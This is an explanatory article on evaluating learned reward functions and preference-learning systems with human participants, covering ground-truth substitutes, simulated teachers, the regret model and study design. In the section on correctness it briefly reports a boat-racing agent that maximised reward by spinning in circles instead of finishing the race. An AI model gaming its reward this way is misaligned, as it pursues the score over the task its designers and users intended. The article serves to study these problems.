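# Human evaluation of learned reward functions and preference-learning systems

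## What a human evaluation of a learned reward tests

In preference learning, people compare examples of behaviour and say which they prefer, and the system infers a reward function from their answers. A reward function gives behaviour a numerical score, and engineers train a robot or AI model to score as high as possible. The approach suits tasks where people can judge behaviour when they see it but would struggle to write a formula for it. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies also use to train language models.

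A human evaluation tests a learned reward function or preference-learning system with people. Participants teach the system, watch the resulting behaviour, answer questionnaires, or do a combination of these, and researchers compare the outcome with that of another system or with a known correct answer. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on which of these things they measured. For example, a participant may enjoy teaching a robot and approve of it afterwards, even though its reward function contains an error that did not show up during the session.

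### One cup, two routes

In a familiar task from this research, a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a seated person. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes experiments with a cup, a laptop and a nearby person on a real seven-jointed arm. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a simulated version in *Asking Smarter Questions* to test a way of choosing better questions. Their participants had to teach the arm to keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and avoid getting near the laptop or the person.

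A trajectory is a record of one trip of the arm, as a sequence of states (where the arm and cup are) and actions (how the arm moves next). The policy is the rule the trained arm follows to choose an action in any state, including on trips that nobody has watched. In a preference query, a person compares two or more trajectories and says which is best.

Many studies assume that the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of measurable features of the trajectory:

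$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, each $\phi$ is a feature, such as the cup's distance from the laptop summed along the trajectory, and each $w$ is the weight the person puts on that feature. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) point out in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that, under this assumption, learning the reward amounts to learning the weights.

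Suppose a reward has two features, clearance from the laptop and clearance from the person. The user cares twice as much about the person, so the weights are 1 and 2. Route A keeps one unit of clearance from each, for a total reward of 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Route B keeps two units of clearance from the laptop but passes directly over the person, for a total of 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2. The user should choose A.

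Real people do not always choose the option they ought to, so researchers need a model of noisy answers. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

With totals of 3 and 2, this gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or a 73% chance that the user picks A. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

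A learning system uses the formula in reverse to search for the weights that make the observed answers probable. Merker and colleagues keep a probability distribution over possible weights, update it after every answer, and choose the next query to reduce uncertainty as much as possible. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, drop the linear assumption and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict which of two clips a person will prefer. In both cases, the learned reward can guide the robot's behaviour.

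Suppose the system swaps the two weights, giving 2 to the laptop and 1 to the person. Route A still scores 3, but route B scores 4, so an arm that maximises this reward will choose B and carry hot coffee over somebody's lap. Whether participants notice the error depends on which routes they see. Suppose a third route, C, keeps two units from the laptop and one from the person. C beats A by 4 to 3 under the correct weights and by 5 to 3 under the swapped weights, so a participant who compares only A and C will agree with the faulty reward.

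The answers also carry limited information. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) observe in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a binary choice does not show how much better the chosen behaviour was, or whether it was any good. If coffee spills on the laptop on both routes, a participant can at most call them equal. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that participants weigh everything that matters. A participant who watches only the laptop can answer every query sincerely and still give misleading evidence about the weight on the person. Merker and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a term for each feature, which falls to zero when the participant ignores that feature.

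### Ease, satisfaction and correctness

User studies of these systems often conflate three claims: that the system is easy to teach, that people are satisfied with the result or trust it, and that the learned reward is correct.

Ease of teaching depends on how much time and effort the process takes from the teacher. Researchers can time the answers, count how many the system needs, and ask participants about workload and usability. This evidence is useful to designers who want people to adopt a system and to organisations that must find staff time for the teaching. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler et al., 2024) treats two perceptions as determining whether people use a system: how easy it is to use and how much the robot changes in response to their input. Neither directly measures whether the learned weights are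 accurate. For example, a system could be very easy to teach because it asks one question and then guesses.

Satisfaction and trust are attitudes to the result. Researchers usually measure them by asking participants to rate the finished behaviour, rank the systems they tried, or say whether they would be willing to use one again. People can trust a robot that does not deserve it, so a study of trust would also have to check whether they rely on the robot more when it performs well than when it performs badly. A hospital or factory that wants to know whether staff will accept a robot needs this kind of evidence.

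A participant's opinion that the reward is correct also counts as satisfaction. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, asked people to rate the statement "The robot learned to perform the task correctly". They separately computed regret, which measures how far the learned trajectories fell short of the intended task. The rating records what people concluded after watching a final trajectory, and they may not be in a good position to judge. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how users can tell whether their feedback improved the policy than to how agents learn from feedback.

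Correctness needs a standard that does not depend on the participant's impression of the system. That standard may be a ground-truth reward, which the study treats as correct and asks participants to teach, or a set of the person's own choices that the researchers kept out of training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define reward alignment as the extent to which a reward function preserves human preferences. Their driving example shows that a reward function can rank individual outcomes as a person would and still rank policies differently. It scores a safe drive at 10, a parked car at 0 and a crash at −50, which matches the order most people would choose. But a policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above leaving the car parked. Anyone who would rather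 stay at home than accept those odds has a different reward function, even though it puts the three outcomes in the same order.

Anyone who trains a policy on a learned reward needs that reward to be correct, because training pushes behaviour towards whatever scores highest, even where the reward is wrong. Muslimani and Taylor describe a boat-racing game in which an agent earned the most reward by spinning in a circle, on fire and hitting other boats, instead of finishing the race. People had written that reward by hand, but a learned reward with the same flaw would encourage the same behaviour. Correctness is also the hardest of the three claims to check. Muslimani and colleagues note that training a policy and watching it takes a lot of computation, and several existing measures of distance between reward functions require a ground-truth reward, which real applications seldom have. A questionnaire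 is much easier to run, which probably explains some of the blurring between the three claims.

In practice, a study can support one of these claims without supporting another. Merker and colleagues had 12 participants teach the cup task under four conditions. Two conditions used an "informed prior", a starting estimate of the weights that kept what earlier demonstrations had taught reliably and discarded the rest. The informed prior clearly improved reward recovery, the closeness of the learned reward to the ground truth (p < 0.001, where p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large). It did not measurably change perceived workload (p = 0.985). When participants ranked the four conditions, the differences were not significant (p = 0.231), and the informed prior without any accompanying explanation came last on average. Twelve participants are too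 few to show that users were indifferent, but the study does show that a large gain in accuracy can occur without a detectable change in perceived workload.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), participants rated a robot that learned from demonstrations and preference queries as better at the task than one that learned from demonstrations alone, and they preferred to train it. They did not rate it as easier to use (p = 0.297), which an overall "user experience" score would have hidden. Several complained about waiting some 45 seconds for each query.

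Some studies are designed to keep the measurements separate. The user study in *CRED* (2026) has one questionnaire for workload, a single item on how easy it was to choose between trajectories, and a separate correlation between the learned and ground-truth rewards. Muslimani and Taylor are less careful in their 16-person study. They present their method's usability for non-experts as a finding, but their evidence is the performance of the trained agents, which did not differ significantly between demographic groups. The survey at the end of the sessions covered age, race or ethnicity, education and expertise, none of which measures usability. With so few participants, the lack of significant differences is also weak evidence that the agents performed similarly across groups. On one task, with 12 participants, the average learning score was about 6,200 for people with a high school diploma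 and 11,000 for those with a bachelor's degree or more.

In psychological measurement, reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same reading of the same thing, and construct validity is whether it captures the quality it is named after. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls construct validity the foundational criterion for any measurement system. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating human-AI systems, warns that a measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, a stopwatch will time a participant's answers very consistently, but the times will not show whether the arm has learned to avoid the person.

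An experiment by Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a seemingly direct question can fail to measure what it was meant to. In virtual reality, 44 participants sorted crates beside a mobile robot and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it kept sufficient distance from others. One group was prompted to answer after every third crate, and on average 93% of their answers were positive. The other group answered whenever they liked, and the average was 78%. The voluntary answers agreed much more closely than the prompted ones with participants' later ratings of how safe they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have encouraged approval because it arrived just as a task was finished. They add that the robot's automatic safety stop made the distance technically "sufficient"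 however people felt about it.

### How often people take part

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with participants other than the studies' own authors. Of those that had, 41% included non-experts, and none gave sufficient demographic information about its participants. The survey's table lists 22 studies with outside participants and 23 without, so the 41% is about nine studies, or one in five of all those surveyed. One paper appears in both columns, so the true share with outside participants is either exactly half or slightly less, depending on where that paper belongs.

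Muslimani and Taylor's survey is modest. They found papers through keyword searches on Google and by looking at what had cited popular works in the field, and they left out purely theoretical papers and everything on language models. A "yes" entry shows only that outsiders took part; the study may not have evaluated ease, satisfaction or correctness with them. Eighteen of the 22 entries give a number of participants, ranging from 4 to 143 with a median of 19.

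No later count seems to have replaced it. The closest is the review in a paper by Coroiu and colleagues. They screened 199 records on robots that learn from human feedback and kept 20 studies published between 2020 and 2025. They included only studies with real participants, so their review cannot show how common such studies are. Researchers most often measured satisfaction and cognitive load, in five studies each, and measured trust and perceived safety in one study each. They usually measured satisfaction with the System Usability Scale, which is a construct validity problem because this ten-item questionnaire is about perceived usability. Ten of the 20 studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies did not recruit people representative of the intended users.

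User studies are scarce mainly because they are expensive, according to Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023) in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. For this reason, and because the studies are complicated, researchers often substitute a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries from a known reward function. Kaufmann and colleagues think simulated answers should remain a core part of testing because they make comparisons between methods cheap and fair. But unlike people, such a program normally does not tire, get distracted or misunderstand the task.

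Human-robot interaction studies often report little about their participants. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of 827 such studies, found that 504 (60.9%) gave no information about participants' experience with computers or robots. Among those that did, 58 included frequent, moderately familiar or expert users, and only 14 explicitly included novices, infrequent users or non-users.

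## Establishing a correct answer to compare with

Researchers can't directly observe a participant's reward function, so a study that judges whether a learned reward is correct has to compare it with a substitute. Researchers get one in four ways: they replace the participant with a simulated teacher, assign the participant a reward function to teach, ask an expert in the task for the right answers, or set aside some of the participant's own choices as the standard. Each substitute leaves out a different part of how a person teaches a system what they want, so a good result means something different in each case.

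### Simulated teachers

With a simulated teacher, researchers know the correct answer because they chose the reward function behind it. The simplest version always picks the clip (a short stretch of a trajectory) with the higher total reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, thought this unrealistic. Their benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing algorithms, kept the perfect teacher as a reference point and added five others, each with one change:

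| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model |
| Mistake | Answers like the Oracle but flips 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Declines to answer when neither clip reaches a minimum total |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 90% of the weight of the step after it |

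The Myopic teacher's discount compounds, so in a clip of 50 steps, the first step has less than 1% of the weight of the last.

Lee and colleagues found that two leading algorithms of the time performed fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake. On a four-legged walking task, the agents even did better with ties and skipped queries than with perfect answers.

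Lee and colleagues accepted that no single simulated flaw might match a real person's behavior, but their 10% error rate was close to what others had seen. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports error rates of 5% to 10% in its experiments with human labellers. These errors seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most other games. In *MENTOR* (2024), people and a program disagreed on 10% to 20% of comparisons.

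The Mistake teacher's errors have no pattern, and it still gives the right answer nine times in ten, so more data will outweigh the errors. But if a person watching the coffee-carrying arm always underestimates how close it passes to the laptop, more answers from that person will only make the system more confident in the wrong weight.

### How closely people match the simulation

Researchers who use simulated teachers usually assume their algorithms would perform about as well with people. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) partly supports this. On most of the Atari games it covers, human feedback did as well as the same amount of synthetic feedback or slightly worse. It often did about as well as synthetic feedback that had 40% fewer labels. The paper suggests several reasons for the shortfall, including labelling errors and inconsistency between contractors working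 on the same run.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) makes a much more detailed comparison. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, once with labels from a program and once with labels from a crowd of 2,033 people. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority decided the label. The program took its labels from each task's built-in reward function, which the researchers also used to score the policies. In the table, a score of 1 means a policy did as well as one trained directly on the built-in reward.

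| Task | Matching labels, first round | Score after first round (crowd / program) | Score after last round (crowd / program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Agreement on individual labels predicted performance poorly. The crowd and the program agreed least about running, but their policies scored most alike on that task. The crowd did better at the start, when the walker's movements were close to random. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties, because the crowd often called two clips equal, which the program never did. Over the full training runs, the two sets of policies performed about equally until the last round of feedback, after which the program's policies did better.

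Metcalf and colleagues attribute the late gap to the difficulty of the judgements, since people may struggle to guide a walker that is already close to the target. But their participants agreed with one another far more in the last round than in the first, which does not fit this explanation well. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that the choices became easier. Alternatively, the crowd may have settled on a standard that differed from the built-in reward. The walker that learned to "walk" from the crowd's labels was in fact running, with both feet off the ground at once. Scoring everything against the built-in reward treats any such difference as a human failure.

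Keeping only the labels that people agreed on did not help. After one round of feedback, policies trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, while policies trained on 100 random pairs scored 0.66 and 0.87.

A majority vote of 50 people also hides how much individuals vary. A 2026 study of ratings by Kharyal and colleagues gives some idea of this variation, though it had only eight participants. Each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated robot tasks and chose how many rating classes to use. Their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Unlike the simulated ratings, the human ratings often differed between clips with similar total rewards. Even so, Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap in performance between agents trained on human and simulated ratings.

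These results justify using simulated teachers to develop algorithms and discard the weak ones. *MENTOR* goes further and suggests, after finding similar learning curves in two domains, that synthetic labels could replace human labels in its other experiments. But similar scores show only that the algorithm can tolerate the differences between human and simulated teachers on those tasks, and the same differences may matter more on another task.

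### Assigned rewards

Researchers can study real people and still know the correct answer by assigning participants a reward function. Participants learn what counts as good in the task and answer the queries accordingly. Their attention, understanding and mistakes are real, so the study can test whether people are able to communicate a given reward through the system. Because participants are not expressing their own wishes, it cannot test whether the system would capture what they want for themselves. The results can also be misleading if participants did not understand the assignment.

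Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, took a lot of trouble to establish a correct answer. In their task, a delivery van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the trip. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and a cell may also contain a coin (+1) or a roadblock (−1). The researchers recruited participants online and showed them these values as dollars. Participants learned the values by driving the van on small maps that each taught one or two ideas, then made two trips on the map used in the study.

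Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, with "same" and "can't tell" among the options, and took a comprehension test. Knox and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who scored poorly on the test or who had ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The sheep check makes sense only because the researchers assigned the reward, whereas in a study of people's own preferences, an answer that looks perverse might be sincere.

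In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) taught 36 participants to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from a reward function. Each function set how much the mushroom's texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell added to or subtracted from its score. The participants then answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions. One group only compared mushrooms, a second also compared them feature by feature, and a third did both and described in words which features mattered. The system learned most accurately from the third group, as it had with simulated answers.

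Peng and colleagues rejected low-effort work, such as blank responses or the same answer to every question. This filter catches people who are not trying, but it would miss a careful participant who misread the sign of a weight.

A participant who does the mushroom sums correctly behaves much like a simulated teacher. The study is therefore a weak test of human judgement, though it is a good way to test whether people can handle the different kinds of query. One survey item was "Describing my preferences was relatively easy", but the preferences were the researchers' own. The delivery task is more like real teaching. Knox and colleagues designed it so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route. This makes an unexpected answer harder to interpret, because the participant may have misunderstood the reward, planned badly, or judged the clips sensibly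 but in a way the algorithm does not allow for.

### Partial return and regret

The main threat to a study with an assigned reward is that participants understand it perfectly and still do not choose as the algorithm assumes. Most algorithms assume that people compare the total reward collected during each clip, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. The regret of a clip is the reward that its decisions gave up, compared with the best possible play:

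$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the clip, $\Sigma_\sigma r$ is the reward collected during it, and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that the van could still collect from position $s$. This version applies when every move has a predictable result. The regret model uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each clip's total reward with the negative of its regret, so a clip with lower regret is more likely to be preferred.

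Suppose the van is six moves from its destination. Every move costs 1, arriving earns 50, and the van can collect each coin only once. The best it can do from here is 50 − 6 = 44.

In clip A, the van drives two moves towards the destination. It collects −2 and could still earn 50 − 4 = 46, so the regret is 44 − (−2 + 46) = 0. In clip B, it drives two moves the wrong way and picks up a coin worth 1. It collects −1 and could still earn 50 − 8 = 42, so the regret is 44 − (−1 + 42) = 3. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose B 73% of the time, because the van collects one more point in B, while the regret model predicts that they will choose A 95% of the time.

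Most people who can see the destination would probably choose A. But both clips contain two moves, so the reward collected differs only by the coin. An algorithm that assumes partial return can fit a consistent preference for A only by giving coins a negative value. The study will then record an error in the learned reward, even though the participant understood the task and answered sensibly.

Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted their participants' answers better. Its average loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the answers people gave, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so even the better model left a lot unexplained.

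The choice of model also affected the driving. With small sets of answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, but with large sets both reached it. Knox and colleagues had collected an extra batch of clips solely to help the partial-return model, which without that batch produced driving worse than random moves.

The two models agree if both clips start in the same place and run until the task ends, and if moves have predictable results. Researchers who show complete trips from a shared start, like the routes in the coffee example, therefore avoid this problem, though they may meet others. In the human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's preferences depended on how capable they believed the agent was. Someone who thinks a robot arm is clumsy may want it to take a wide detour around the laptop,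 but would find the same detour wasteful in an arm they thought was precise.

### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm's assumptions. They used the delivery task and compared each of three interventions with a control group. The first showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. The second taught participants to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

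| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train and test on the same task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train on one task, test on another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

Displaying the quantities is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that the system is supposed to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training failed to carry over to a new task because it tired people. Participants trained on regret reported more trouble focusing than those trained on partial return. The control group's answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement. In a further experiment, where tunnels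 sent the van to random places, neither reworded question significantly shifted people towards its intended model, and one significantly shifted them towards the other model.

Closer conformity to a preference model usually led to better learned rewards, but training people to use partial return on the same task made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the partial-return model. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so researchers cannot tell from people's answers whether the learned reward is off by a constant. That constant can reverse the goal, because a van that receives −1 for each move should hurry to its destination, while one that receives +1 should drive around forever.

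The evidence for these interventions is weaker than it appears from the p-values. Most of the groups were small, and the tests compared individual answers even though each person gave dozens. The researchers also excluded many participants for poor comprehension or attention: 19 of 49 in the same-task training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first question experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

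Such training can make a test less realistic, depending on who will use the finished system. A company that employs people to label data can give them the same training, which is then part of the system being tested. But a household robot will have to learn from people who have not been taught about regret, so a study that trains its participants may overstate how well the robot would learn at home.

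Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change only how people express a reward function, not the function itself. But they assigned participants the reward function, so their experiments could not show whether the same training would change what people want. A study can address much of this problem by including an untrained group that sees a neutral question, as theirs did, and using that group's result as the estimate for ordinary users.

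### Expert labels

Researchers who have no reward function to assign can ask an expert on the task to judge the trajectories and treat those judgements as correct, as in one study that uses the game Lunar Lander. Expert labels are most useful when a task has right answers that beginners tend to miss. A specialist in human movement would probably have noticed that the crowd's walker was running. Knox and colleagues point out that their regret model assumes people can recognise good decisions, and that this assumption is less likely to hold when people lack expertise.

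However, an expert's reward function is as hidden as anyone else's. A match shows only that the learned reward ranks behaviour as that expert does, so if experts disagree, the result depends on which of them the researchers asked. Experts' authority also has limits. An engineer may know best whether a movement strains the arm's joints, but the person in the chair knows better how close the arm should come.

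### The participant's own choices

For matters of comfort and taste, the participant's own choices are the best available standard. Researchers can keep some of a participant's answers out of training and count how many of them the learned reward predicts. This method does not require a ground-truth reward or ask participants to adopt someone else's goals.

Held-out choices test only what their queries cover. If those queries come from the same pool as the training queries, they will have the same gaps. In the coffee example, choices between routes A and C would not expose the swapped weights. Researchers can reduce this risk by including queries that require a trade-off between the features, such as a choice between A and B.

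People's inconsistency also limits how well any reward can predict their answers. Suppose somebody has a 73% chance of preferring A to B under the Bradley-Terry model. If researchers ask twice and the answers are independent, they will match only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), even though the person's reward function has not changed. The true reward would predict only 73% of such answers. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible or quite poor, and researchers need to repeat some queries to find out which.

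Agreement between people cannot replace this check. In the study by Metcalf and colleagues, nobody could label the same pair twice, so the low agreement in the first round might mean that individuals were wavering or that they held steady but different views.

Participants who answer the same question again too soon may simply remember what they said. If they answer much later, their standards may have changed. Kharyal and colleagues expect such changes as an agent improves, so their method lets raters add or merge rating classes during training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people also responded differently when they believed a system would learn from their answers. They conclude that such answers are more like survey responses than measurements of a stable preference.

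Some researchers also use what people do as evidence of what they want. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had participants assemble pizzas with a robot. Their system learns from the buttons people press to give feedback and from how they do their own part of the job, on the assumption that the same preferences govern both. Combining the two signals improved the system's estimates in simulation, and results with real users showed a similar trend.

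People's own behavior can be the wrong answer to compare with. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu et al., 2017) found that people tended to want a car that drove more defensively than they did. They preferred the style they thought was their own, but their actual driving was more aggressive. If researchers had used that driving as the correct answer, a system could have matched it perfectly and still given these people a car they did not want.

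## Choosing conditions, participants and statistics

Researchers can score a learned reward against a known ground truth, but the score means little without a comparison. If the correlation is 0.75, readers need to know what another system would have scored with the same people, task and number of answers.

### The comparison

*A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* (Hoffman and Zhao, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a roboticist shows five students a video of a robot that walks beside people. Four say they would trust it. This isn't enough to conclude that the robot's new algorithm works, because four out of five may be a low score for a robot of this kind, and the students may just have been polite. Hoffman and Zhao advise researchers to include the words "compared to" in their hypothesis and to choose a fair baseline rather than one that is easy to beat.

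A preference-learning study with only one condition cannot separate the effect of the learning algorithm from other influences on participants' approval. People who teach a robot arm for half an hour and then approve of it may be responding to its smooth motion, which the manufacturer programmed, or to the novelty of working with a robot.

Studies usually compare a new method with a rival algorithm. Muslimani and Taylor compared an existing algorithm, PEBBLE, with their own method, which first trains the reward model on poor behaviour labelled with the lowest possible reward. They gave both algorithms the same number of answers to learn from, and gave PEBBLE the examples of poor behaviour too. Otherwise the new method might have performed better simply because it had more data.

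Types of feedback are harder to compare fairly, because a demonstration takes longer than a choice between two clips and usually contains more information. Using the same number of inputs for each type therefore favours demonstrations. It is often better to match the teaching time, since the user or employer has to supply it.

A third option is a sham learner, which asks the same questions through the same interface but discards the answers. It shows how much of a good result comes from the experience of teaching. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had 369 people solve word puzzles in one experiment and 100 in another. None had help from an AI, but those who believed they did expected to perform better. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* cites an earlier study that found a placebo effect on satisfaction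 with social media controls that did nothing. In Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, Welsch concludes that many studies in the field may have been skewed in favour of AI systems.

No published preference-learning study seems to have used a sham learner, though the risk is probably at least as great in these studies. A participant who has just answered 30 questions about what they want has good reason to see their own wishes in whatever the robot does next.

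The sham should end by showing the behaviour produced by a fixed reward that a sensible designer would use without asking anyone, because random behaviour would be too easy to beat. The user study in *CRED* suggests that such a reward can score higher than some learned ones. In its tabletop task, the ground-truth weights were −0.1 for passing over fruit, −0.1 for accessories, −2 for electronics and −1 for the length of the route. The median correlation with the ground truth was 0.97 for the new method and 0.75 and 0.51 for the two baselines. A sham that treated all four features as equally bad would score about 0.71, assuming that the features vary over equal ranges. In the navigation task, the same sham would score about 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the new method and 0.57 and 0.38 for the baselines.

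The comparison puts the real learners at a slight disadvantage because they started without assuming that any feature was bad. But a designer would normally know that some features were bad, and two of the three systems might have done no better in the navigation task than a designer who asked nobody.

When participants teach their own preferences, researchers can also show each person a reward learned from somebody else's answers. If people like it as much as their own, the system may have learned what most people want but little about the individual. Both designs involve deception, so the experimenter has to tell participants the truth afterwards.

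### Separating two changes

New systems often differ from old ones in more than one way. *CRED* generates routes by working out what the robot would do under different guesses about the weights. It also changes the surroundings, for example by moving objects on the table, so that those routes differ in informative ways. A comparison with an older method can show that the combination works, but not which part is responsible for the improvement.

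A factorial design solves this by testing every combination. Suppose a study produced these average correlations with the ground truth:

| | Ordinary surroundings | Redesigned surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routes | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Routes from guessed weights | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The new routes alone add 0.10 and the new surroundings alone add 0.05, but together they add 0.30. Half of that gain comes from combining them, which statisticians call an interaction. Testing only the top-left and bottom-right cells would reveal the 0.30 gain, but not how much of it came from the routes, the surroundings or their interaction.

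*CRED* tested all four combinations of its two changes with simulated teachers, and removing either change made learning slower or less accurate. Its user study had only three conditions, to avoid tiring participants, and none of them tested one change without the other. The user study therefore supports the method as a whole, but the evidence that each change helps comes only from simulations.

When participants are split equally among the four cells and each person is in only one, detecting an interaction takes four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size for either change. This is because the interaction estimate has twice the standard error.

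### The same people or different people

In a within-subjects study, each participant tries every condition. Someone who rates every robot highly raises the scores in all conditions, so their generosity cancels out when the conditions are compared. In a between-subjects study, each participant tries only one condition, so a generous rater raises only that condition's average.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a between-subjects study needs 64 people in each of two groups. A within-subjects study needs 34 people in total if their scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5.

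But participants get tired or bored during a study, and they also become better teachers. After one round with the coffee-carrying arm, they know to watch the person as well as the laptop. Researchers usually counterbalance, which means varying the order of the conditions across participants. Three conditions have six possible orders and four have 24. For four conditions, a Latin square uses only four orders, putting each condition once in each position, so 12 participants can be split evenly, three to an order. Hoffman and Zhao also recommend long breaks or a practice round where counterbalancing is impractical, and a statistical check for order effects in every case.

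Counterbalancing cannot fix carry-over that runs mainly in one direction. Suppose one condition explains which features the robot is unsure about and a plain condition does not. People who see the explanations first will take that knowledge into the plain condition, making it look better than it should. People who start with the plain condition have nothing comparable to carry over. Researchers can check for this by comparing only each person's first condition, but the comparison is then between subjects and has far less power. If they expect strong carry-over, separate groups are the better choice from the start.

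A study with separate groups has to assign participants to them at random. Hoffman and Zhao warn against putting morning arrivals in one group and afternoon arrivals in the other, and even against strictly alternating between groups.

It helps to check what participants did, because a paper may mislabel its design. Muslimani and Taylor describe their study as between-subjects, but each participant taught both algorithms, which makes it within-subjects. The design affects which statistical test is suitable. They analyzed their simulations with Welch's t-test, which assumes that the two sets of scores are independent. On the human data, that test would ignore the pairing and could miss differences that a paired test would find.

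### Who takes part

Authors make poor participants because they know how the algorithm uses each answer and which condition they hope will win. Their answers can show that the software works, but they are weak evidence that other people could teach it.

Students are the usual alternative because they are nearby. All 25 participants in the *CRED* study came from a university campus and were aged 20 to 39. Crowd workers are more varied and much cheaper to recruit in large numbers, but Hoffman and Zhao point out that they may be multitasking and some take part in dozens of studies a day. Crowd workers also normally watch a video of the robot, which is a poor test of whether they would let it carry hot coffee past them.

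Experts are necessary when the task requires their judgement, but they are hard to recruit; one study using the game Lunar Lander had 11 practitioners. For claims about adoption or ease of use, the best participants are the people who will use the system.

Researchers sometimes make claims about groups that few of their participants belong to. Of Muslimani and Taylor's 16 participants, 12 had expertise in AI or machine learning and another came from elsewhere in computer science, so their claim about non-experts is based on three people.

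### Instructions and the experimenter

Instructions can give participants some of the preferences that the system is supposed to learn from them. In the same study, participants judged clips of a pole that was supposed to swing up and balance. The researcher went through written advice with them, which was to prefer the clip in which the pole was visibly higher. The advice also ranked other cases. For example, a pole spinning in rapid circles was usually worse than one that barely moved.

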